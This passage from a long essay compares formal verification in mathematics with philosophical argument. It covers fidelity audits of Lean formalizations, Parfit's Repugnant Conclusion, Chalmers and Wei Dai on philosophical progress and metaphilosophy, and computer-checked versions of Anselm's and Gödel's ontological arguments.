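How much the mismatch matters depends on what a reader wants to use. A reader who relies only on the final theorem needs that theorem to be stated faithfully, and can treat Lemma 8.6 as a helper lemma. The weaker bound was evidently good enough, since the rest of the Lean proof went through. But the Lean code doesn't support the paper's version of Lemma 8.6, so anyone who wants to use that version in other work has to check the prose.

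### What the undecidability result covers

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. They imagine a textbook with an endless list of polynomial equations. For a given equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0, the textbook's author defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

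The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if some n gives an equation with no solution. Otherwise there is no smallest such n, and r is undefined. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so a careless translation would set n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept it.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen prove that no program can decide for every entry whether n exists, even if it can consult an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. They can make the question harder without limit by adding more alternations of "for every" and "there is" to the definition of n. They conclude that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, by which they mean any problem in an infinite hierarchy of increasingly hard ones.

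The theorem covers one source of ambiguity, whether a described number exists, across an infinite family of descriptions. It rules out a translator that always gives either a faithful translation or a correct report that none is possible. It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and Bastounis and colleagues say a trustworthy translator would have to do this. A translator could also add "if n exists" to the statement as a hypothesis and leave the reader to determine whether n exists. Mickus and Petkevičius describe the result too broadly when they summarize it as a proof that checking whether meaning is preserved is undecidable.

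The result also has little to do with the mistakes in the audits. People have no general method for deciding whether n exists either, yet an expert can see at once that Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem is missing a hypothesis. Much as with the halting problem, no method works for every case, but authors can write in a way that makes their own case easy to check.

### Why shared definitions keep the task small

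Judging whether a formal statement says what was meant resembles conceptual work because no formal rule settles it. One could write the intended meaning in another formal language and have a machine compare the two versions, but someone would then have to judge whether the new version was faithful. Translating the formal statement back into English leads to the same problem.

The comparison also requires deciding which differences matter. The experts in the *Paper2Lean* study accepted some statements with added assumptions because the rest of the paper made clear that the author had intended them. The annotators in the LeanTrail study treated a rounded threshold as harmless, but GPT-6 Sol did not. Stricter readers would have reported lower fidelity rates for the same code.

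Mathematicians have an advantage, though, because they usually agree on the concept before anyone writes the code. They know what a simple group is and only have to check whether the Lean code describes it. When someone points out that 0 is a counterexample, nobody defends the faulty statement. Bai and colleagues repaired all 21 discrepancies their experts found.

A shared library reduces the work further because people can check a definition once and then use it in many theorems. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a growing collection of open problems stated in Lean, contributes its new definitions to the shared library Mathlib. But Bastounis and colleagues warn that one mistranslated statement in Mathlib could undermine everything built on it.

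But frequent use also tests a definition. If Mathlib's definition of a continuous function were wrong, people would find that they could not prove familiar facts about continuous functions, or could prove absurd ones. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) applied a version of this test to 200 formal statements of research problems. For 50 problems that mathematicians had already solved, it confirmed that the known answer led to a proof of the formal statement. This does not guarantee that each statement is faithful, but it would expose many mistakes that make a statement false.

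Definitions that an AI system writes for a single project get no such test. Avigad and colleagues describe a team that was formalizing a result about packing spheres in eight dimensions when a company produced its own AI-written version. The team found it easier to replace that code with better code, also written with AI's help, than to clean it up. The complaint is mainly that unused code contributes little to mathematics, but lack of use also makes its definitions harder to trust. People who checked the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis could rely on definitions that others had already examined, whereas readers of the Hodge conjecture's formal statement will have to examine most of its definitions themselves until Mathlib has its own versions.

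## Why a valid conceptual argument can leave its question open

Mathematicians who check a formal statement about simple groups already agree on what a simple group is, but philosophers often don't agree on an argument's terms and premises, and then valid logic does not settle the question. Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox is a good example because it needs only a little arithmetic, and the people who disagree about it accept its logic. The paradox belongs to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

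### The mere addition paradox

Suppose a number measures how well each person's life goes. A life above 0 is worth living, a life below 0 is worse than no life at all, and a life at 1 is barely worth living. Compare three populations that are alike in every other respect that matters morally:

| Population | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
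| A+ | The same 100 at 10, plus 100 others at 1 | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| B | The same 200 as in A+, all at 6 | 1,200 | 6 |

Three principles seem plausible:

1. Mere addition: adding people whose lives are worth living, without affecting anyone else, does not make an outcome worse. So A+ is not worse than A.
2. Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, and one has both a higher average and more equality, that one is better. So B is better than A+.
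3. Transitivity: if B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

If "not worse" means "at least as good", the three principles together imply that B is better than A. A life at 6 is still decent, but the same steps apply to B. Adding 200 people at 1 brings the average down to 3.5, and leveling everyone at 4 gives 400 people at 4. Adding 400 more at 1 brings the average down to 2.5, and leveling everyone at 3 gives 800 people at 3. Each further round doubles the population and brings its welfare closer to 1, and each new population is better than the one before. By transitivity, an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than 100 people with excellent lives.

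The general version, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, is that however large and happy a population is, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. In *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, Rocché presents the paradox as an inconsistency between the three principles and the denial of this conclusion.

*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) reaches the conclusion in a single round of two changes. The starting population is one million people at welfare level 100. The first change raises them all to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. The second puts everyone at 3, which is above the previous average of 2. In this version the original people gain from the first change, so it is harder to object to.

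### Which premise to give up

According to Huemer, people who reject the conclusion most often deny the first premise. Average utilitarians do so because they rank populations by average welfare, which falls from 10 to 5.5 when the extra people arrive. But as Arrhenius (2013) points out in *Repugnant Conclusion*, their view strangely ranks one person living a life of constant torture as worse than a population of millions in very slightly less torment.

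Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson also deny the first premise. On their critical-level view, a life makes an outcome better only if its welfare is above some positive level. If the level is 3, each life contributes its welfare minus 3. Then A is worth 700, A+ is worth 500 and B is worth 600, so A is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that this view has an unwelcome result too. With the level at 3, adding 100 people at 1 subtracts 200 from the total, while adding one tormented person at −10 subtracts only 13. Adding the tormented person would therefore be better than adding the 100 people, whose lives are worth living.

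In 1986 Parfit suggested a view that conflicts with the second premise. He imagined that people lose the best things in life one by one as the population grows, first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" are left. If no quantity of muzak and potatoes can make up for losing the best things, some of the levelling steps make the outcome worse. Arrhenius objected that one can go from the best kind of day to the worst in tiny steps, each no worse than a pinprick. On Parfit's view, some number of days of one kind must then outweigh any number of days of the next kind down, even though the two kinds differ by no more than a pinprick.

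Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity. Temkin argues that how bad an outcome's inequality is depends on which outcome it is compared with. The inequality in A+ doesn't count against A+ in a comparison with A, because it arises only from adding people, but it does in a comparison with B. The usual reply is the money pump, a coherence argument that alignment theorists also use. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X would pay a little for each swap and end up with what they started with. Giving up transitivity may not help much anyway, since *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* proves similar impossibility results without assuming it.

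In 1984 Parfit had considered another reply. A+ might be neither worse than A nor as good as A, because the two are not fully comparable. B could then be better than A+ without being better than A. Huemer designed his version, in which the original people gain, partly to block this reply.

Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö accept all three premises and the conclusion. Peter Geach and Judith Jarvis Thomson would reject the comparison, because they hold that things can be good for someone or good of their kind, but that no outcome is simply better than another.

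None of these philosophers accuses the others of a mistake in logic. Researchers have used proof assistants to confirm some other philosophical arguments, and they could do the same for this derivation, but all of these philosophers could still keep their positions.

### Running an argument backwards

A valid argument shows that its premises cannot all be true if its conclusion is false. Anyone who is sure of the premises must therefore accept the conclusion, while anyone who is sure the conclusion is false must reject a premise. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, quotes the saying that "one person's modus ponens is another person's modus tollens" (modus tollens is the backwards inference, from a false conclusion to a false premise). He describes philosophers who deliberately start from a conclusion they reject, look for the premise they would have to deny,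 and deny it. They may be surprised by what this commits them to, but they can usually accept it.

This can be the sensible response. Huemer gives the example of Zeno's paradoxes, which are ancient arguments that nothing can move. People know that things move even if they cannot find the flaw in the arguments. But intuitions can also be wrong, and Huemer proposes five signs that an intuition needs revising:

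- It conflicts with other intuitions that are firm and widely shared.
- A plausible bias or mistake would explain why people have it.
- More than one independent argument counts against it.
- It has little support from other intuitions and no good theoretical explanation.
- The opposite view has a natural explanation.

He thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion shows all five. For example, people who compare the two worlds may imagine living in each and notice which they would prefer. This leaves out how many other people get to live. They are also bad at imagining large numbers, so a billion people feel much the same as a million.

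These are good reasons to trust the intuition less, but they do not show that it is false. As *The Repugnant Conclusion is not a problem for the total view* points out, biases may only make a false conclusion seem more repugnant. Huemer also has to defend the premises. He supports the first by arguing that everyone who would exist in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer the one with the added people. A defender of a critical level can reply, without contradiction, that an outcome may be worse even though nobody in it has grounds for complaint, though Huemer finds this hard to believe.

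### Separate doubts about each premise

A reader can find every premise of a valid argument likely and still have little reason to believe the conclusion. The conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability that at least one premise is false is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of being false. If the premises have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability of the conclusion is therefore at least

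1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₙ)].

If a valid argument has five premises that are each 90 percent likely, we can be sure only that its conclusion is at least 50 percent likely (1 − 5 × 0.1). The probability that all five premises are true is about 59 percent (0.9⁵) if they are independent, and 50 percent if no two can be false together. The conclusion may be more likely than the premises are together, since it could be true for some other reason.

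The calculation resembles the one for a reader who might misjudge steps in a long proof. That reader can reduce the doubt by rechecking the steps, but someone unsure about the mere addition principle will probably be just as unsure after rereading it.

*Confidence in the premises of the Repugnant Conclusion* reports a small survey of readers of an online forum about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as effectively as possible. Fourteen people gave probabilities for three premises much like those above, with medians of 85.5, 90 and 98 percent. To be consistent, anyone who held exactly these views would have to give the Repugnant Conclusion at least 73.5 percent. The six who also rated the conclusion gave it a median of only 27.5 percent. They were not inconsistent as a group, because when each person's three premise ratings were multiplied together, the median product was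 also 27.5 percent. Six people are far too few to show what philosophers or the public think, but their answers illustrate how doubts about separate premises can combine.

By the same formula, someone who gives the conclusion a probability of 5 percent must have doubts about the premises that add up to at least 95 percentage points. Logic does not determine how to divide that doubt among the premises. One person might put nearly all of it on mere addition and another on transitivity, and both would be consistent.

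### Definitions in mathematics and philosophy

Philosophers can also respond to an argument by reinterpreting its terms. Many people imagine a life barely worth living as one of misery. Tännsjö thinks the typical life in a rich Western country is not much better than a life barely worth living. The huge population then consists of people living much as his readers do, and the conclusion seems less repugnant. The reply may be right about ordinary lives, but someone worried about a world of people close to misery can say they meant something else.

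Mathematicians had a similar argument about whether a picture frame is a polyhedron. They could end it by choosing a definition and proving a theorem about whatever fits. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant explained why philosophers cannot do the same. A mathematician creates a concept by defining it, so the definition cannot be wrong. Philosophers analyse concepts that people already have, such as cause or right, and can never be certain that the analysis is complete. Kant therefore thought that a definition should come at the end of a philosophical inquiry. The contrast is less sharp than he made it, since geometers also had some idea of a polyhedron before they defined one. But they could give up that idea more easily than people can give up what they mean by a good life.

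Friedrich Waismann gave another reason why ordinary concepts resist definition. In "Verifiability" (1945) he imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. Our use of the word "cat" does not determine whether this creature is one. We could add a rule for giant cats, but other unforeseen cases would remain. Waismann called this open texture and distinguished it from vagueness, since a word with no unclear cases today may still be open to new ones. The lengths of a triangle's three sides, by contrast, describe it completely. The word "better" may also have open texture. People learn to use it for choices among meals, jobs and policies, and their practice may not determine how it applies to populations of many billions.

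Rudolf Carnap thought that philosophers could replace inexact concepts instead of trying to capture them exactly. He called this replacement explication in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). For example, zoologists replaced an everyday concept of fish, which included whales, with a narrower one. Carnap wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful in general laws and as simple as the other aims allow. He held that, because the old concept is inexact, we can sensibly ask only whether the new one is satisfactory, not whether it is right.

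A philosopher could explicate "better" as "having a higher total of welfare". The Repugnant Conclusion then follows by simple arithmetic, because enough lives at welfare level 1 will exceed any total. Nobody would dispute the calculation, but Parfit's opponents would still ask whether the new concept is an acceptable replacement for the old one, which the proof does not show. Zoologists could defend their concept of fish by showing that it groups together animals with much in common, but ethicists have no comparable test that both sides accept.

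The usual method for making such choices is reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman described it for rules of inference in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and John Rawls named it and applied it to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People compare their general principles with their judgements about particular cases and revise whichever seem less secure, until the two fit together. Huemer and the critical-level theorists have both followed this method, though he revises a judgement about a case and they revise a principle. Rawls left open whether everyone who followed it would reach the same views.

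### Why a disputed axiom does less harm

Mathematicians also disagree about premises. The axiom of choice states that for any collection of non-empty sets, some function picks one member from each, even if nobody can describe a rule for picking. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and move them to form two balls, each the same size as the first. This is about as hard to believe as the Repugnant Conclusion, and some mathematicians treated it as a reason to reject the axiom. Émile Borel had already done the same with a forerunner of the result.

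People who reject the axiom of choice can still agree that it implies the theorem about the ball. Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the other standard axioms of set theory cannot refute the axiom of choice, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it, assuming in both cases that those axioms are consistent. Mathematicians can therefore state it as a hypothesis. Proof assistants track such hypotheses automatically. Lean lists three standard axioms for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and one of them is a form of choice. Gödel's work also implies that any statement about whole numbers that can be proved from the standard axioms with choice can be proved without it.

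Philosophers can do something similar. If the three principles are true and all populations are comparable, the Repugnant Conclusion follows. Philosophers who disagree about the paradox can all accept this conditional. Arrhenius has proved a stronger result, that no theory of population ethics satisfies a certain set of conditions that each look weak and plausible. He sees three ways to respond: give up one of the conditions, become a sceptic about this part of ethics, or explain away the theorem's significance.

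The conditional statement is often not enough, though. Mathematicians can study set theory both with and without the axiom of choice, and nobody has to pick one. But a government deciding whether to encourage a larger population has to choose a policy, and a theorem that begins with "if" does not establish whether its hypotheses are true.

The hypotheses of a conceptual argument are also harder to list in full. The numbers in the paradox make sense only if one scale can measure every kind of welfare, which Parfit's example of Mozart and muzak calls into question. An author can answer each objection by adding an assumption, but the added assumption may be as controversial as the conclusion. Chalmers finds the same pattern when philosophers use formal or scientific results. They need a further premise to connect the result to the philosophical question, and opponents usually deny that premise.

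### How far philosophers agree

In 2020 David Bourget and David Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers to take the second PhilPapers survey of philosophical views. Of the 1,785 who completed it, 62 percent accepted or leaned towards moral realism, roughly the view that there are moral facts, and 26 percent favoured anti-realism. On the mind, 52 percent favoured physicalism and 32 percent favoured its denial. In ethics, 37 percent chose virtue ethics, 32 percent deontology and 31 percent consequentialism, with some choosing more than one. Among those who had also answered in 2009, most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points.

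Only 23 percent of those invited completed the survey. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about 80 percent identified with the analytic tradition. Multiple-choice questions also miss positions that do not fit the options. Even so, the resulting errors would have to be very large to hide a consensus.

Disagreement over today's big questions does not by itself show that philosophers have made little progress, since people tend to think of a question as big partly because it is still open. In his 2014 paper, Chalmers therefore asks how far philosophers have come to agree on the big questions of the past. He compares the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900 with those in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). By Chalmers's count, mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of Hilbert's problems and partly solved seven, while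 philosophers had not reached universal agreement on any of Russell's.

According to Chalmers, the immediate reason is that philosophers can nearly always deny a premise without giving up much. He calls an argument decisive if it uses only premises and inferences that the community regards as undeniable, or as deniable only by giving up a great deal. Mathematicians and scientists have decisive arguments for surprising conclusions, but philosophers have few.

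Chalmers considers seven deeper explanations and thinks each may be partly right. The most popular among philosophers is that once people find a reliable method for answering a philosophical question, they stop calling it philosophy. Physics and psychology split off this way. But this does not explain why the remaining questions have been so hard to answer, and psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body.

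Another explanation is that philosophers talk past each other because they use words differently. Chalmers thinks this is common, but that a real disagreement often remains after they have clarified the words. A third is that philosophical claims are far removed from observation. Mathematical claims are too, so this doesn't explain why philosophers have nothing that works as well as axioms. The other explanations are a lack of objective truth in some areas, social pressures in the profession, the limits of human psychology, and evolution. Chalmers concludes that a full account is still missing because nobody has shown what is distinctive about philosophical questions.

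He does not infer that nobody knows the answers. A person might have a good argument and know its conclusion even though able colleagues reject it, but outsiders cannot easily tell who that person is. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) describes persistent scepticism about relying on expert testimony to settle philosophical questions, even though philosophers divide their work into small technical problems as if they could rely on one another's findings. A physicist can use a mathematician's theorem without checking it, but it is much less clear what someone working on population policy should take from a philosopher's defence of the Repugnant Conclusion.

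### What philosophers do establish

Only 4 percent of the philosophers in the 2020 survey thought there had been no philosophical progress, while 42 percent thought there had been a lot. Chalmers agrees that philosophers have learned a great deal, mostly about smaller questions. They have ruled out specific theories and shown how one view commits people to another. A refuted theory usually survives in a more sophisticated form, so philosophers eliminate positions a few at a time.

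One of his examples is the claim that knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier imagined a man called Smith who has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and has ten coins in his pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in their pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and justified, but it does not seem to be knowledge.

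In 2020, 24 percent of those who answered the relevant question still accepted or leaned towards the old definition. Some of them may have understood "justified" in a stricter sense that excludes Smith's case. Either way, philosophers agree less about this standard example than they often imply when they cite it as a settled refutation.

Chalmers's other example is closer to mathematics. David Lewis showed in 1976 that absurd results follow from the tempting rule that the probability of "if A then C" is always the probability of C given A, written P(C | A). They follow if the rule holds for a person now and will still hold when they learn whether C is true.

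1. If they learn that C is true, the probability of "if A then C" becomes P(C | A and C), which is 1.
2. If they learn that C is false, it becomes P(C | A and not C), which is 0.
3. Their present probability must be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely each case is. This is 1 × P(C) + 0 × P(not C), which is just P(C).

So P(C | A) would always equal P(C), and learning A could never change the probability of C. But learning that a fair die has landed on an even number raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. The general rule is therefore false. Bas van Fraassen kept a version of it by letting the meaning of "if A then C" depend on a person's beliefs. This is another case of changing a term's meaning in response to an objection, but here everyone can see exactly what changed and which step of the argument the change blocks.

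Philosophers can also agree about what an argument fails to establish. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?*, argue that a theory of population ethics is not inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Some of the 29 authors think the conclusion is true, some are unsure, and some think it makes no sense. Their agreement stops a single intuition from ruling out a whole class of theories, but it does not help anyone choose among the theories that remain.

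### A slow method that nobody can write down

Chalmers suggests that if people are not intelligent enough to answer the big questions, more intelligent artificial beings might eventually answer them. People would then need a way to judge the answers. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, thinks people do not understand philosophical reasoning well enough to do this with confidence.

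In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai describes philosophy as what people do when they have no established method for answering a question. It may be a completely general way of solving problems, but it is very slow. People have therefore done best when they used it to find faster methods, such as those of science and logic, and then used those methods to answer particular questions. Dai hopes that metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well, could lead to a faster method for philosophy too.

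Dai contrasts philosophy with mathematics, where a proof can end a debate, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and fixing errors. In philosophy, there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough. Dai compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can change its answer as often as it likes. The computer solves a problem if its answer is eventually right and never changes again, but there is no signal that an answer is final.

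The halting problem shows how such a computer could work. To answer whether a program stops, the computer first writes "no" and then runs the program. If the program stops, the computer changes the answer to "yes". Its final answer is always correct. But if the program runs forever, someone watching would see "no" and never know whether the answer would still change. A philosopher who has found the right answer may be in the same position, because another counterargument could always appear.

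This is only an analogy, because nobody has stated philosophical problems exactly enough to place them in a complexity class. Some philosophical debates may also continue for the ordinary reasons Chalmers lists. A commenter on the post rejected the idea that philosophy solves problems at all. On this view, philosophers are good at asking questions and breaking them into pieces that scientists can answer.

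If the analogy is roughly right, training an AI system to do philosophy by imitating people would be difficult. Dai divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas and arguments, evaluating them, and gradually changing how one does both. Developers could perhaps train a model on people's evaluations. But there are few examples of people proposing important new ideas, and the gradual changes happen in people's heads, where nobody can record them. A model that had learned only to evaluate might eventually reach different conclusions from people, and nobody would have a good way to tell in advance.

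Another commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking them against one another and against human reasoning set aside for testing. The commenter thought people could start to trust the models if they continued to agree as they improved. Dai replied that all the models might fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought of, so nobody would know to test for it.

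Four years later, in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), Dai reported making little progress and finding almost nobody else working on the problem. One commenter doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy, and thought that people reason badly about abstract questions unless they regularly test their ideas against reality, for example by building institutions or technology. Dai accepted that there might be no correct way and wished more people would study that possibility, but asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever clarified by building a company. The commenter answered that practical work had made them less confused about their own values and decisions. That may be true, but Huemer and his opponents still could not use such work to decide which premise to give up.

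## Philosophical arguments put through proof software

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz hoped for a universal formal language in which people could reason about metaphysics and morals much as they do about geometry. Two people who disagreed could then say "Calculemus" ("let us calculate") and work out who was right.

Since the 2000s, a few philosophers and computer scientists have written philosophical arguments in a formal language and had a program look for a proof, a contradiction or a counterexample. They call this computational metaphysics. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) mentions an early success in finding an error in a theorem about Plato's Forms that a published paper had left as an exercise.

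### Anselm's argument

In the eleventh century, Anselm of Canterbury described God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Such a being must exist, he argued, because otherwise one could conceive of something greater. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta published a formal version in 1991. In their logic, "there is such a thing" can be true of something that does not exist, so existence still has to be proved. They used three premises:

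1. There is a conceivable thing such that nothing greater is conceivable.
2. Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
3. If the conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable does not exist, then something greater than it is conceivable.

The second premise justifies the word "the" in the third, because if two things fitted the description, one would be greater than the other, and the lesser would not fit.

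Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave the argument to PROVER9, a program that searches for proofs. They reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) that the argument needed only the third premise. But PROVER9's language has no way to write phrases of the form "the so-and-so". Such phrases are awkward for logicians. Rushby's example in *Computational Metaphysics* is "The present King of France is bald". Since France has no king, it is unclear whether the sentence is false or defective, and what its negation would be.

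Oppenheimer and Zalta had therefore paraphrased "the" away, but their paraphrase was faulty. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), they explain that they had blurred the difference between saying something about "the F" and saying that there is such a thing as the F, which made the proof too easy. With a better encoding, PROVER9 needed all three premises. They acknowledge that the philosopher P. Garbacz had noticed some of the problems in 2012. PROVER9's deductions were valid, but the formal argument did not express what Oppenheimer and Zalta meant.

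The faulty version still led them to a valid argument with one premise, which they wrote out by hand:

1. Suppose that the thing than which nothing greater is conceivable does not exist.
2. By the third premise above, something conceivable is greater than it.
3. In this logic, a simple statement about "the F" is true only if there is such a thing as the F. So there is such a thing, and it fits its description, which means that nothing greater is conceivable.
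4. This contradicts line 2, so the thing exists.

They had argued in 2011 that having only one premise makes it easier to focus on whether the argument is sound. This is true, but it does not help Anselm. Line 3 shows that the second half of the premise can never be true, so the premise means that if God does not exist, something impossible follows. That is equivalent to saying that God exists, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has just as much reason to doubt the premise.

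### Gödel's argument

In 1970 Kurt Gödel showed the logician Dana Scott a short sketch of his own argument for God's existence. Scott presented a slightly modified version in a seminar, and word of it soon spread. It takes "positive" as an undefined term for certain properties and states axioms about it. In outline, Scott's version runs:

1. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both. Anything that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive.
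2. It follows that every positive property could belong to something. A property that nothing could have would imply every property, because there could be no exceptions. It would then imply its own negation, and both would be positive.
3. A God-like being is one with all the positive properties. Being God-like is itself positive, so a God-like being is possible.
4. Necessary existence is positive, so any God-like being exists necessarily.
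5. It is therefore possible that a God-like being exists necessarily. In the logic used here, whatever is possibly necessary is true. So a God-like being exists, and by line 4 it exists necessarily.

The fourth line relies on essence. An essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that necessarily implies all its other properties. A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.

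*Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2013) put Scott's version of Gödel's proof through several programs. The logic of these programs has no symbols for "possibly" and "necessarily", so the paper represents each statement as a function whose value is true or false at each possible world. "Necessarily p" means that p is true at every world that is possible from the current one. Automated provers found proofs of the theorems, and the proof assistants Coq and Isabelle checked them.

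A program called Nitpick confirmed that Scott's axioms are free of contradiction by finding a model, an imaginary universe in which they are all true. *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument* (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025) describes one with a single world that contains a single God-like being. But a universe this small gives no reason to think the axioms are true of ours.

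Gödel's own manuscript is inconsistent. Its definition of an essence does not require the thing to have the property, and a prover called LEO-II found that a contradiction follows:

1. Nothing is different from itself. The property of being different from itself therefore implies every property, and under Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything.
2. If a thing existed necessarily, there would have to be something with each of its essences, including this one. So nothing could exist necessarily.
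3. Necessary existence is then a property that nothing could have, so it implies every property. Gödel's axioms make it positive, so every property is positive, along with its negation. This contradicts the first axiom.

According to Kirchner and colleagues, LEO-II found the key property, being different from itself, by blind guessing. Scott had added the missing requirement because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. The philosopher Robert Adams had already noticed that Gödel's definition makes an impossible property an essence of everything, with undesirable consequences, but he had not derived the contradiction.

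The mathematician Timothy Chow called the inconsistency a minor, fixable bug. In *Odifreddi*, a mailing-list discussion, Benzmüller (2022) replied that he knew of no earlier report of it. Both seem right, since the repair takes only a few words that already appear in Gödel's earlier notes, yet readers had missed the contradiction for decades. Once the program had found it, people could check whether it was real without defending or rejecting a premise.

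### Modal collapse and the word "positive"

Scott's axioms also imply modal collapse, meaning that everything true is necessarily true. The philosopher Howard Sobel had noticed this before the programs confirmed it. Suppose it is raining. Then a God-like being has the property of existing while it is raining. Being God-like is an essence of that being, so it implies this property. Since there is a God-like being in every possible world, it is raining in every possible world.

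Many philosophers consider this collapse unacceptable because it seems to rule out free will. C. Anthony Anderson avoided it by allowing some properties to be neither positive nor negative, and by changing the definitions of "God-like" and "essence". Melvin Fitting applied "positive" to fixed sets of individuals instead of properties whose members can vary between worlds. Programs confirmed that both versions avoid the collapse and still prove that a God-like being exists. A drawback of Anderson's version is that it allows several God-like beings that differ only in properties that are neither positive nor negative.

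Others accept the collapse. *On the Maximality of Positive Properties and Modal Collapse* (Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller, 2026) argues that Gödel wanted it, and that the weakened versions allow for a "smaller" God. It also argues that the collapse threatens free will only if one assumes that the world is limited. As with the Repugnant Conclusion, some people accept a surprising consequence and others reject a premise to avoid it. The software can only confirm that each position is consistent.

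The programs also helped find shorter arguments. Benzmüller's *A Simplified Variant of Gödel's Ontological Argument* (2022) does not use essences or necessary existence. Mühlenbeck and Benzmüller give a form of it with three axioms: being different from oneself is not positive, anything implied by a positive property is positive, and being God-like is positive. If nothing were God-like, being God-like would imply being different from oneself, which would then be positive, contradicting the first axiom. So something is God-like. Since the axioms hold in every possible world, something is God-like in every possible world.

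This proof is easier to follow, and it is easier to see what to doubt in it. The second axiom no longer includes "necessarily implied", so together the first two axioms mean that every positive property belongs to something. But a reader might think that being perfectly just is positive even if nobody is perfectly just. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller accepts that theologians and philosophers now have to examine the new variants.

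The programs also check proofs without using the meaning of "positive". Benzmüller and Scott tried to prove that there is an evil being, defined as one with all the properties that are not positive. Gödel's axioms rule this out, since such a being would have to be different from itself. But if "negative" replaces "positive" in the axioms, one can prove by the same reasoning that an evil being necessarily exists. This being has exactly the same properties as Gödel's God-like being. The proof applies to any collection of properties that satisfies the axioms, whether or not the collection has anything to do with goodness. Benzmüller and Scott conclude that it is still controversial whether the axioms are convincing and capture the idea of God that Gödel had in mind.

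### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

Zalta has also developed a general theory of abstract objects, which include fictional characters and numbers. In this theory, an object can have a property by exemplifying it or by encoding it. Allan Pinkerton, a real detective, exemplifies being a detective, while Sherlock Holmes only encodes it, meaning that the stories give him that property. Holmes does exemplify being a fictional character. A central axiom is that for any condition on properties, some abstract object encodes exactly the properties that meet the condition.

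Without some restriction, the axiom leads to a contradiction, the Clark–Boolos paradox. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let a be the abstract object that encodes only K.

- If a exemplifies K, then a encodes a property that it does not exemplify. The only property it encodes is K, so it does not exemplify K.
- If a does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, namely K. So it does exemplify K.

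Zalta had blocked this by not allowing definitions of properties to mention encoding, except in phrases beginning with "the". *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) reports that this exception brought the paradox back. The construction starts with a property that everything has, such as being self-identical. It then defines the property of being an x such that "the thing that is x and encodes something it does not exemplify" is self-identical. If x encodes something it does not exemplify, the phrase refers to x and the statement is true. Otherwise the phrase refers to nothing and the statement is false. The new property therefore applies to exactly the same things as K.

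Daniel Kirchner found the problem while encoding the theory in Isabelle. He wanted to confirm a basic rule, that a thing has the property of being such-and-such exactly when it is such-and-such. Isabelle could not derive the rule for some properties defined using the word "the". Kirchner and colleagues then assumed the rule for those cases, derived a contradiction, and rewrote the derivation as a proof that people could read.

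Zalta, a co-author, accepted the result. The theory now allows definitions of properties to mention encoding, but the paradoxical definitions do not pick out any property. The revision lost no important theorems.

The project also had to translate Zalta's theory, which starts from relations, into Isabelle, whose basic objects are functions. Kirchner and colleagues represented abstract objects as sets of properties, so Isabelle could prove facts about those sets that are not part of the theory. They therefore added a layer in which proofs could use only the theory's own axioms and rules. This layer prevents one kind of mismatch between a theory and its representation in software, but it does not show that Holmes really is an object that encodes properties. A philosopher who denies that there are fictional objects therefore has no reason to change their mind.

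### Does the choice of logic take a side?

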